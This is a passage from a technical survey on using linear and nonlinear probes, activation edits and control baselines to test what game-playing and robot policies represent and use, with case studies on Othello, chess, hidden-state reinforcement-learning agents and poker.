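For game data, the blocks must consist of whole episodes, because a probe trained on half an episode could easily compress the other half. A plain code, which uses one bit per frame for a binary label, is also a poor reference when the label is unbalanced. If an enemy is visible in 6% of frames, the label's entropy is only 0.33 bits per frame, so a code based on the base rate alone achieves a compression of about 3 without any activations.

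### Should a probe be weak or strong?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour weak probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data, which is a constraint when there are only 20 episodes.

The opposite case comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, who argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe. If the purpose is to estimate how much information the activations $Z$ carry about a label $T$, then any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

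$$I(T;Z) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid Z)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the label's entropy and $H_q(T \mid Z)$ is the probe's expected loss in bits. For the enemy label above, a loss of 0.15 bits per frame would mean the information is at least 0.18 bits, apart from sampling error. A better probe can only tighten the bound, so there is no reason to weaken the probe on purpose. On this view, there is also no difference between a probe that reads a feature and one that learns the task.

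The argument is valid, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that it has an awkward consequence. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself. They therefore conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Similarly, as long as Othello-GPT's activations preserve the list of moves, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and recover the board, perhaps even from an untrained network.

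They also propose measuring the gain over a control, which is how much more information the activations contain than a reduced version of them. When the control was word vectors that ignore context, BERT, another early language model, gave more information about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. It gave more information about grammatical relations between words in every language, but at most 12% more.

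The right probe capacity depends on the question. A strong probe is better for testing whether the player's health survives at all in the sample of image patches that Cortex receives. A linear probe is better for testing whether the policy has computed that an enemy is ahead. The study of strategic games gives a further reason to use linear probes. Every component that reads a transformer's residual stream begins with weighted sums, so the next component can use a linearly readable feature immediately. Nonlinear features may still be useful to the policy because a later layer may be able to decode them, but a single-layer policy head cannot.

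### Reading the scores together

A low score can be checked by testing whether a linear probe can predict the policy's most probable action from the last vector. The policy head computes that action from the same vector with weighted sums, so if the probe fails, the recording or the fitting has probably gone wrong. A low score could also mean that the architecture can't represent the state. Allchin ruled this out for the networks trained by reinforcement learning by training the same kind of recurrent network directly on the hidden state, which gave an accuracy of 1.00.

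| Pattern of scores | Justified reading |
|---|---|
| High accuracy, recovery near zero | The probe barely beats the commonest label on accuracy. Balanced accuracy or AUC may still reveal some information. |
| Shuffled labels score above chance | The procedure has a bug or a leak, and none of the scores can be trusted yet. |
| The raw input scores as well as the activations | The feature was already readable, so there is no evidence that the policy computed it. |
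| The activations beat the raw input, but an untrained network matches them | The architecture is enough to make the feature readable, so there is no evidence that training did. |
| Time, score or last action nearly matches the activations | The probe may be detecting the shortcut. |
| The activations clearly beat the raw input, the untrained network and the shortcuts | Training made the feature easier to read. Whether the policy uses it remains open. |
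| The nonlinear probe does well and the linear one badly, on the trained network only | The layer probably holds the feature in a nonlinear form, or the label needs a different form. |
| The nonlinear probe also does well on the untrained network or on control labels | The probe may be computing or memorising the answer itself. |
| $R^2$ is below zero | The probe overfitted, or the test data differs from the training data. The size of the negative number says little about the policy. |
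| Every probe fails | These probes could not read the feature from these activations with this much data. The policy may still represent it at another layer or token, or in another form. |

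## Testing whether the policy uses what the probe reads

A probe can beat every baseline and still read something that has no effect on what the network does. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues showed this for BERT, which learned to predict words people wrote, much as an imitation policy learns to predict moves people made. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it still predicted words. Based on their reported figures, recovery was 0.63 for a probe that detects where phrases start and 0.53 for one that detects names. Removing the information about names cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 83%, but removing the information about phrase starts left it at 94%. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09.

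### Predicting what an edit should do

Suppose a chess policy reads only the list of moves, and a linear probe can tell from its activations whether the player to move is in check. The rules allow an exact prediction here, because a player in check may only play moves that end the check. If the policy uses this feature, changing it to "not in check" should shift probability towards moves that ignore the check. The test has five steps:

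1. Choose positions with a check from games that played no part in fitting the probe.
2. For each position, use a rules library to list the moves that only the check makes illegal.
3. Run the policy up to the probed layer and edit the activation so that the probe reads "not in check".
4. Let the remaining layers run on the edited activation.
5. Measure how much probability the listed moves gain, and compare this with the gain from control edits.

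Researchers have applied variants of this procedure to Othello-GPT, Karvonen's chess models and Maia-2.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, call a probe direction faithful only to the extent that the output after an edit matches the correct output for the new value of the feature, so it isn't enough for the edit just to change the policy's moves.

For many features, the game's rules don't determine the correct output. Low health doesn't force a Quake player to retreat, and an imitation policy should do whatever its demonstrators did. A researcher can load the same saved game twice with different health values and record the policy's action probabilities in both versions. The researcher can then edit the activations from one version to represent the other's health value, and check whether the action probabilities move towards those recorded in the other version.

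### Three edits and a control

Let $w$ and $b$ be the weights and constant of a yes-or-no probe. Dividing by the length of $w$ gives a unit direction $u$ and a score $s$:

$$u = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad s = \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The score is positive when the probe answers "yes", and its size is the distance from the boundary between the two answers.

| Edit | Formula | New score |
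|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of the direction | $h' = h + \alpha u$ | $s + \alpha$ |
| Flip the component | $h' = h - 2su$ | $-s$ |
| Project the component out | $h' = h - su$ | 0 in every state |

Adding is useful to test several strengths, flipping to test a specific prediction, and projecting out to test whether the policy depends on the feature. If the probe has several classes, the direction from class $j$ to class $k$ is $w_k - w_j$, scaled to length 1.

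Suppose an activation has a score of +2. Flipping it to −2 means subtracting $4u$, an edit of length 4. Any edit of that length might disturb the policy, so a change in its actions could have nothing to do with the feature. The natural control is an edit of the same length in a random direction $r$, which changes the score by $4\,(r \cdot u)$. In 512 dimensions, $r \cdot u$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$. The average size of the change is therefore

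$$4 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.14$$

A typical random edit moves the score from 2 to about 1.86 or 2.14, so the probe's classification stays the same even though the edit moves the activation as far as the flip does. If random edits produce the predicted actions as often as the flip does, the test gives no evidence that the policy uses the feature. One random direction may be unusual, so the researcher should try many.

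Random directions can be too harsh a control. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that a random edit may disrupt a network more than the targeted edit does, because activations normally vary along far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. It adds a control that uses the directions of 20 other features from the same sparse autoencoder.

Random noise can be too weak a control. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) replaced a language model's hidden state during its reasoning with the state from a mention of a different candidate answer. The model mentioned that candidate next in 70% of cases. Random noise of the same length had this effect in 0.3% of cases, and a state from a random point in the same reasoning had it in 8.6%. The targeted swap far exceeded both controls, but an effect of 8% would have seemed large if noise had been the only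 control.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes another control, which uses the direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. This shows how much of an effect could come from the probe-fitting procedure, regardless of what the labels mean.

### Removing a feature completely

Projecting out one direction seldom removes a feature, because a new probe can often find it along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the step in a test they call amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier, projected out its directions, and continued until no new classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. To remove information about 12 broad parts of speech, they had to project out 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%.

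The procedure may also remove other information that correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the broad parts of speech. It recovered only to 74% for grammatical relations between words, for which they had removed 738 dimensions.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the original method gave no evidence that the model used the targeted property. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of all the others. For grammatical relations, this lowered accuracy from 94% to 79%, while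 removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. A third method, LEACE, lowered it to 87%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original experiment's 87-point drop suggested. For a game policy, mean projection is a good first choice because it is simple and removes little besides the targeted property.

### When an edit has no effect

If an edit doesn't change the policy's moves, the policy may still use the feature, because another copy may remain in the activations, as with parts of speech in BERT. Training a new linear probe on the edited activations will reveal any copy that such a probe can read.

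Later layers can also recompute the feature. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. In Cortex, editing only the newest frame's summary token would leave 163 other vectors unchanged, and attention could restore the feature from them. The researcher can check whether this happens by probing the later layers during the edited run. If the feature has returned, she can repeat the edit after every block or edit all the tokens.

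The probe's direction may also be wrong even when its predictions are accurate. Emneby and colleagues trace this to principal directions along which the activations hardly vary. Even a direction unrelated to the label has a small covariance with it by chance, and an unpenalised probe divides this covariance by the direction's variance to get its weight. With $n$ examples, the weight is typically about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the label and of the activations along the direction. With $\sigma_f = 1$ and 10,000 independent examples, the weight is about 0.01 if $\sigma_v = 1$, but 10 if $\sigma_v = 0.001$. The probe's direction then consists mostly of components along which the activations hardly vary, and moving the activations along it may have no effect. A ridge penalty helps because it shrinks these weights the most.

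In a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states, an unpenalised probe predicted the probabilities of those states with about 40 times less squared error than the best ridge probe, but edits based on it had about 110 times more error than edits based on the ridge probe. In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues tried to change the decade in which the model placed a person's birth. Editing along the unpenalised probe's direction worked no better than leaving the model alone, while editing along a ridge probe's direction roughly halved the error.

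Too large a penalty also made the edits worse, so they recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the edits rather than by how well the probe predicts. They made this choice without separate test data. A game study should make it on validation episodes.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit may succeed because it pushes the activations outside their normal range. A score of −2 is reasonable if the policy reaches such scores in real play, but not if real "no" states all score between −1 and 0. It is safer to copy the component from a real state in which the feature has the other value:

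$$h' = h + (u \cdot h_{\text{source}} - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Emneby and colleagues used this edit on Llama. It produces a score that occurs in practice, although that score may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation.

Imitation policies pose a further problem because the features we care about often correlate with the action. If players usually turn left when an enemy is on the left, a probe for "enemy on the left" may instead detect that the policy is about to turn left. Flipping the probe's direction in the policy's activations would then make the policy turn right, as predicted, even though the direction doesn't represent the enemy's position.

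The risk is greatest at the last layer. If the policy head is a single layer of weighted sums and gives action $a$ the weights $v_a$, then adding $\alpha u$ changes the score of that action by

$$\alpha\,(v_a \cdot u)$$

This change is the same in every state, but the right response to an enemy depends on the situation. A healthy player turns towards the enemy, while a badly hurt one may turn away. The researcher should therefore edit an earlier layer and include states in which the same change to the feature should lead to different actions. A direction that only encodes "turn left" will not produce the expected action in some of these states.

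### Agents that learned from reward

Allchin's study of hidden machines illustrates the full procedure well because the true state and its consequences are known exactly. Each machine has a few states, and every symbol moves it from one state to another. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and receives a reward of 1 only if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest task, parity, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent is rewarded if the final count is even. If the agent gets to choose the last symbol, it should choose 0 when the count is even and 1 when it is odd.

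The best possible chance of success can be calculated backwards from the end. Let $\delta(q,a)$ be the state that follows state $q$ after symbol $a$, and let $V(q,r)$ be the best chance of success from $q$ with $r$ symbols left. Then

$$V(q,r) = 0.5\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1) + 0.5\,\operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1)$$

with $V(q,0)$ equal to 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Comparing an agent's success with this maximum separates poor play from bad luck.

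Some agents played badly even though a probe could read the state. In one task, where the machine accepts sequences ending in 1000, the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above the majority rate, but the agents achieved only 41% of the best possible success. On tasks like this, both linear and nonlinear probes could read the state in the agents' own play and in random play, so the choice of probe or data doesn't explain the mismatch.

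Allchin then edited the state direction in agents trained on a similar task, where the sequence has to end in 101. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, the agent switched to the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same length. Three of the five runs were above the random level. Allchin also ran the test on seven agents whose training included an extra loss for predicting the true state. These switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits.

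Whether a policy uses what the probe reads can vary between training runs, so a result from one imitation policy may not hold for another trained in the same way. The two runs at the random level do not prove that those agents ignored the state, since redundant copies of the state or a poor probe direction could produce the same result.

The agents' failures to learn the state are less relevant to imitation. The state was hard to read in 86 of 103 machines where no symbol merges two states into one, compared with 20 of 50 others. Allchin proposes that later random symbols hide the effect of early choices on the reward. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely. Imitation does not have this problem, because the loss compares the policy with a demonstrator at every step.

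### Robots that encode the target but pick up something else

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that, like game imitators, were trained on demonstrations. The policies act on camera images and a written instruction. In each simulated scene, the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach, for example from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk", and kept everything else the same. The robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

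Linear probes on those two policies identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because the probes read the average activation of the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name. The result shows that the activations still contained the name, but not that the policy had connected it with the object on the table.

The policies did use language to some extent. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut one policy's success rate from 98% to 12% on tasks that differ in their goals, but only from 98% to 65% on tasks that differ in the objects to pick up. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with the same target, so a policy can predict the demonstrator's movements from the picture alone.

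Game recordings can contain the same kind of pairing. If Quake players always reach a certain corridor after opening its door, a policy can learn to walk forward there just by recognising the corridor. A probe may still decode "door open", but the recordings have no examples of players in that corridor with the door shut. A researcher can create that situation in the game and see whether the policy's actions change.

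Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction rather than the activations, so their experiment shows that the instruction seldom controlled which object the robot chose, but not where in the network the information lost its influence. They don't claim to have found the cause. An instruction also gives the target directly, whereas a game policy usually has to compute a feature such as a threat. If a threat is decodable only after several layers of computation, training probably produced it for some reason, so the policy is more likely to use it than to use a word copied from the input. Testing whether it does still requires editing the activations.

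## Policies that see only the moves: Othello, chess and poker

Othello is the most thoroughly studied game for policies that receive only a list of moves. Chess adds human players, and poker adds hidden cards.

### Random games and expert games

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on synthetic games. The championship dataset had about 140,000 games between people, with a fifth set aside for validation. The synthetic training set had 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and each token started as a random vector, so the input didn't show which squares were neighbours.

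Games played at random are good training data for teaching a policy the rules. If a position has $N$ legal moves and the player picks each equally often, the best prediction gives each a probability of $1/N$, with an average loss of $\log N$, or 2.30 for ten moves. A policy that gave half its probability to the strongest of the ten moves and split the rest evenly among the other nine would have an average loss of 2.67, so training on random games penalises a preference for good moves. On championship games, that preference lowers the loss, but experts rarely play bad moves, so their games contain little evidence that those moves are legal.

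The table gives the share of positions in which the network's most probable move was illegal, and the share of squares that probes misclassified at their best layer. Answering "empty" for every square would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Illegal top moves | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
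| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The synthetic network could have memorised its games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. In games that did open with C5, its top move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. It can't have memorised those games, although some of the same boards may have appeared in its training data through other openings.

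### Why the first linear probes failed

The linear probe's recovery was 0.57 for the synthetic network, compared with 0.43 for the untrained network. The nonlinear probe's recovery was 0.96 for the synthetic network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors on summaries of the moves that include which player placed each disc but don't simulate any flips. These predictors reached 80% accuracy, while the linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74%. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips.

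As described earlier, the problem was the labels, and linear probes did well once Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg switched to "mine" and "yours" in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. One square is enough to show the effect. Suppose the network has a direction for the square F4 whose component is +1 when the disc is mine and −1 when it is yours. Here is a disc that stays black for several turns until White flips it:

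| Moves played | Side to move | Disc on F4 | Player-relative label | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| 11 | White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| 12 | Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| 13 | White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| 14 | Black | White | Yours | −1 |

The fixed-colour label stays "black" for the first four rows while the component changes sign every turn. A probe that learns "positive means black" from the first row is wrong on the second. (When White finally flips the disc, the colour changes but the component doesn't.)

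Nanda and colleagues could train their probes on up to 3.5 million games, though about 100,000 samples were enough in practice. They used 512 games to decide when to stop training and 1,000 others for testing. Accuracy with player-relative labels rose from 90.9% at the first layer they report to 99.6% near the end of the network. A linear probe with fixed-colour labels never exceeded 75%.

Because the test games were new, leakage between positions of one game can't explain the 99.6%. Li and colleagues had split their samples at random, which doesn't rule out such leakage. The untrained-network baseline is less helpful because it scored only 34–37%, which is worse than always answering "empty" and suggests a problem with how the probe was fitted. Garg's predictors are a better comparison. They reached 81% on the player-relative labels, and the linear probe closed 92% of the remaining gap to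 a perfect score.

The network's attention may help explain why it uses this code. Some attention heads, the units that gather information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Since players normally alternate, a head can do this by attending to every second move. Occupancy is even simpler, and a probe could already tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step.

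### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new state, starting in the middle of the network and repeating the edit at each later layer. In an example they show, the next layer undid the first edit, and the change persisted only after further edits.

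They then compared the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ moves that would be legal on the edited board, and counted both missing and wrong moves. Editing reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more convincing because the network can't have learned a stock response to a board that never occurs.

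With the player-relative probes, simply adding a direction to each layer worked as well, leaving 0.10 errors. The same edit could also erase a disc, which never happens in a legal game. This left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin retrained the network on 5 million random games and extended the editing experiments. Changing a single layer was often enough for an edit to work. In one case, though, flipping the corner disc on A1 also flipped B2 in the probe's reading, and the network then gave a low probability to a move that should have stayed legal. Its moves fit the board that the probe now reported instead of the intended one. The directions for the two squares overlap, either in the network itself or because the probe picked up a correlation between neighbouring squares.

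Baldwin also replaced the network's whole activation vector for the latest move with one computed from the board of another game. The network still largely separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Across roughly 28,000 such replacements, the edit worked best at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. This is probably because the network has begun to compute moves from the board by layer 6, and the replacement erases the results.

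Another experiment edited the model's representation of whose turn it is. Othello players must pass when they have no legal move, so counting moves does not always show whose turn it is. Baldwin's probe read this with over 99% accuracy. When an edit in an early layer reversed it, the later layers rebuilt most of the board with the colours swapped, and the predicted moves changed to match, with a few mistakes. Passes also cause a small error in the labels of Nanda and colleagues, who assigned "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number was odd or even. These labels are reversed after a pass, which may explain part of the drop in probe accuracy they saw late in games.

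### One board model or many local rules

These experiments show that the network trained on random games holds a representation of the board that probes can read, and that its moves depend on this representation. Probing the finished representation can't show how the network computes it.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that the model works out the board using many heuristics, rather than by starting from the opening position and applying one move after another. One of these rules says, roughly, that if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". The rule is often right, and when it is wrong, later layers usually correct the result. A probe's reading of a square often changes back and forth between layers, as one would expect if the model were adding up many unreliable rules.

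Lin and colleagues found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. About 75% of them fall into small groups that single neurons in three of the later layers detected with an F1 above 0.99. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers barely affected other moves and lowered the probability of its own move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron is essential. In the final layer, switching off these neurons raised the probability of the move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that the final-layer neurons even out the probabilities, which training on random games rewards.

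Later work by Singh and colleagues (2025), *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, is consistent with this. They described individual neurons by logical rules about the board and found that the rules for trapping the opponent's discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

Commenters on the post by Lin and colleagues argued that the network could hardly use anything other than a "bag of heuristics". Applying up to 60 moves in order takes up to 60 steps, and the network has eight layers. It also can't carry a finished board forward from one move to the next. If layer 6 completes the board after move 20, only the layers above it can read that result at move 21, so layer 6 can't use it to compute the next board. The network has to reconstruct each board from partly processed information about all the earlier moves.

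Another commenter compared the network to an electronic circuit for addition, in which each gate performs a simple local operation and no gate contains the algorithm. The important question is whether a short description generates all the local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, uses a family of rules that can be described this way, each defined by a tile, a direction, and the number of discs to flip before reaching a disc of the other colour. If all the network's rules followed such a scheme, they would amount to the rules of Othello applied everywhere at once. Lin and colleagues' example is wrong in some positions, which suggests that at least some of the network's rules don't follow such a scheme.

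The two descriptions are compatible, because the network can assemble a board from local rules and then use that board to choose moves. But it may not always work in that order. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most empty squares have discs on every side, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the network's board still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to have more than one way to find a legal move.

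### Where local rules should fail

A network that relies on rules that are only usually right should make mistakes in unusual positions. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed a test that needs no probe. They sampled a board and two move sequences that lead to it, then looked for a continuation that the network accepts after one sequence but rejects after the other. The network accepts a move if it gives that move more than a small threshold probability. The legal continuations are the same after both sequences, so a network that relied only on the current board would pass.

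According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the network trained on synthetic games passed, but one trained on championship games treated the same board as different states. The championship network also produced mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves was replaced by other legal moves.

Cao and colleagues take this to mean that a network can almost always choose legal moves, and a probe can decode the board from it almost perfectly, even when it has mostly memorised sequences. Li and colleagues' results don't really support that. Their championship network chose illegal moves 5% of the time and its best probe misread 9% of squares, so both measures already showed that it was worse.

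A policy that imitates people may also fail the first test for a good reason. If strong and weak players tend to reach a position by different routes, the earlier moves are evidence of how strong the players are, and a good imitator should use that evidence. The invalid games are harder to justify.

Even the synthetic network becomes less reliable as games get longer. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves, which stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. (This is compatible with an illegal top move in only 0.01% of positions, because the probability is usually spread over several moves.) They also found that linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and three kinds of violation from one another, such as playing on an occupied square. A simpler detector, which used only how far the activations moved from one turn to the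 next, had an AUC of 0.68, or 0.75 on the features of one type of sparse autoencoder, which is better than chance but much too weak to rely on.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses its board representation when it learns a new task. They fine-tuned Othello networks on small datasets with randomly generated outputs and examined how the networks generalized to other games. A network that built on its board representation would tend to treat two move sequences alike if they led to the same board. The Othello networks did not do this, although they had played legally nearly 100% of the time before fine-tuning. This is compatible with the editing experiments, since a network can use the board to predict moves even if it doesn't draw on it when fine-tuned for another task.

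In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models. They report up to 99% accuracy at matching internal features to the board without supervision, and similar features across models. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model. The results show that the finding isn't peculiar to one architecture, but a board representation assembled from local rules would be just as easy to find.

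The philosophical literature is split in the same way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a persuasive example of a network that maintains an internal model of a changing world. Freeborn argues for "fractured understanding", in which a network captures real regularities but spreads them over locally reliable fragments. Freeborn's description fits the evidence better, particularly for the network trained on human games.

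### Chess from human games

That network had far less data than the synthetic one, and Karvonen suspected that this, rather than the human origin of the games, explained its poor results. The chess networks described earlier, often called Chess-GPT, learned from about 120 times as many human games as the larger of the two championship Othello sources contains. The eight-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network 99.8%. In a random sample of 100 games played by Chess-GPT, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so memorised games can't account for the high rate of legal moves.

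Karvonen's probes classify each of the 64 squares into one of 13 classes, one for empty and one for each of the six kinds of piece in each colour. They were trained on 10,000 games and tested on 10,000 others, all outside the networks' training data. The best probe for the 16-layer network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, and the best for the eight-layer network classified 99.1% correctly.

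Probing an untrained network gave about 75%, because many of the labels are easy to predict. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, and many pieces spend much of the game where they started. The written record also gives the piece that moved and its destination, except for pawn moves, which give only the destination. Scores for individual classes separate trained from untrained networks more clearly. For bishops, the F1 was about 0.48 on the untrained networks and at least 0.985 on the trained ones.

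Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one. The larger network therefore used twice as many layers to form a slightly more accurate representation of the board, rather than forming it early and using the remaining layers to choose a move.

To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen chose a piece that a network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations. The written record of moves stayed the same. If the edit succeeds, the network should make moves that are legal on a board without the piece. For the 16-layer network, the share of such moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0% over 5,000 positions.

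The edit did more than stop the network from moving the piece, although that could explain part of this rise. After the edit, 92.0% of moves were legal on the board without the piece, but only 85.4% were legal on the original board. At least 6.6% of moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone, such as moving a queen onto its square. The unedited network almost never made moves that were illegal on the original board. The edit was still imprecise. In Karvonen's example, deleting one pawn made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct.

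### Inferring who is playing

Human chess games, unlike random Othello games, involve players of different skill. Karvonen's probe for player skill separated weak from strong players far better on the trained networks than on untrained ones. Skill was easiest to read at the final layer, unlike the board. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill alongside the board and possible moves, and that the estimate influences which move it selects.

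Editing the network's activations supports the view that its representation of player skill affects its play. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played against the chess engine Stockfish, set to its lowest level.

| 16-layer network's win rate | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
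|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Although Karvonen checked that over 98% of moves stayed legal, the falls in win rate alone would prove little, because many kinds of damage make a policy play worse. Damage can't easily explain the rise in win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Random moves probably look like weak play, so the network continues the game as a weak player would. The skill probe classed 99.4% of games with random moves as low skill. The probe's own direction worked nearly as well as the difference of averages, with a best win rate of 42.2%.

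Baldwin tried something similar in Othello, with a less clear result. Each player in these games had a preferred corner, chose the available move closest to it 80% of the time, and otherwise moved at random. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy. However, a probe on a network trained without any such players reached 93%, because discs pile up in the preferred corner and it can be inferred from the board.

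Edits could make a move towards a different corner the most probable one, but the old preference never disappeared. They also immediately changed the probe's reading of the board, though the reading recovered over the following layers. So despite the 99% accuracy, Baldwin did not have a direction that represented only the player's preference. The six-point gap over the other network suggests that the trained network holds some extra information about the preference, but doesn't show in what form.

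### Hidden cards in poker

In Othello and chess, there is only one right answer to what stands on a square. A poker player can't see the opponents' cards, and neither can a policy that receives only what that player observed. The most it can represent is a probability for each possible hand, which poker researchers call a belief. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, write the prediction of the next token $x_{t+1}$ after a history $h_t$ as

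$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, h_t)\, p(z \mid h_t)$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, such as the opponents' cards. In Othello, $p(z \mid h_t)$ is 1 for the actual board and 0 for every other. In poker it is spread over many hands and changes with each action. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand 20% of the time and raises with 80% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is

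$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

A probe for a belief should therefore predict 0.5 here, whatever cards the opponent holds. A probe that had to predict the actual cards would get a mediocre score even if the policy's beliefs were perfect.

Kamel and colleagues trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture to fill in tokens removed from the records of simulated six-player hands of Texas Hold'em, in which players combine their own hidden cards with shared ones on the table. The training data contained more than two million hands, and the simulated players differed in how often they raised, called and bluffed.

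The first label was hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind. Because most hands are weak, the study limited how many examples each common rank could contribute. A linear probe reached about 80% accuracy and a nonlinear one about 98%. But hand rank depends only on cards in the input, so it involves no belief about hidden cards. The nonlinear probe was already about as accurate at the first layer, where it may have been computing the rank itself from the individual cards. Scores for an untrained network would help settle this, but the study doesn't report any.

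The gap between the probes also fits poorly with the study's own theory. Kamel and colleagues prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum over the belief. They argue that if the network stored its belief in linear form, linear probes should be able to recover these probabilities. The same reasoning applies to hand rank, since each full state of the game has one rank, yet the linear probe misclassified about a fifth of the hands. The belief could be stored nonlinearly, or the probed layers might not contain it.

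The second label was equity, a player's chance of winning the hand, estimated by simulation. Kamel and colleagues hid all the private cards except one player's. The nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates, so a linear fit between the two would explain at most about 35% of the variance. The scores were best in the early layers and declined in later ones. Equity involves uncertainty, but much of it depends on the player's own cards. A pair of aces is strong before anyone has acted, so a probe could predict equity fairly well without information about what the opponents' actions reveal.

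In the third test, they removed the token for an action such as a fold or a call and trained probes to predict it from the activations. Both kinds of probe were right about 80% of the time. Removing the token prevents the probe from reading the answer directly, but the network was also trained to fill in missing tokens, so this result mostly confirms that it learned its task. The notation may also help, because an amount follows a raise and cards follow a showdown. Comparing the probes with always guessing the most common action, and with a predictor that sees only the neighbouring tokens, would show how much of the 80% accuracy requires more information than these baselines use.

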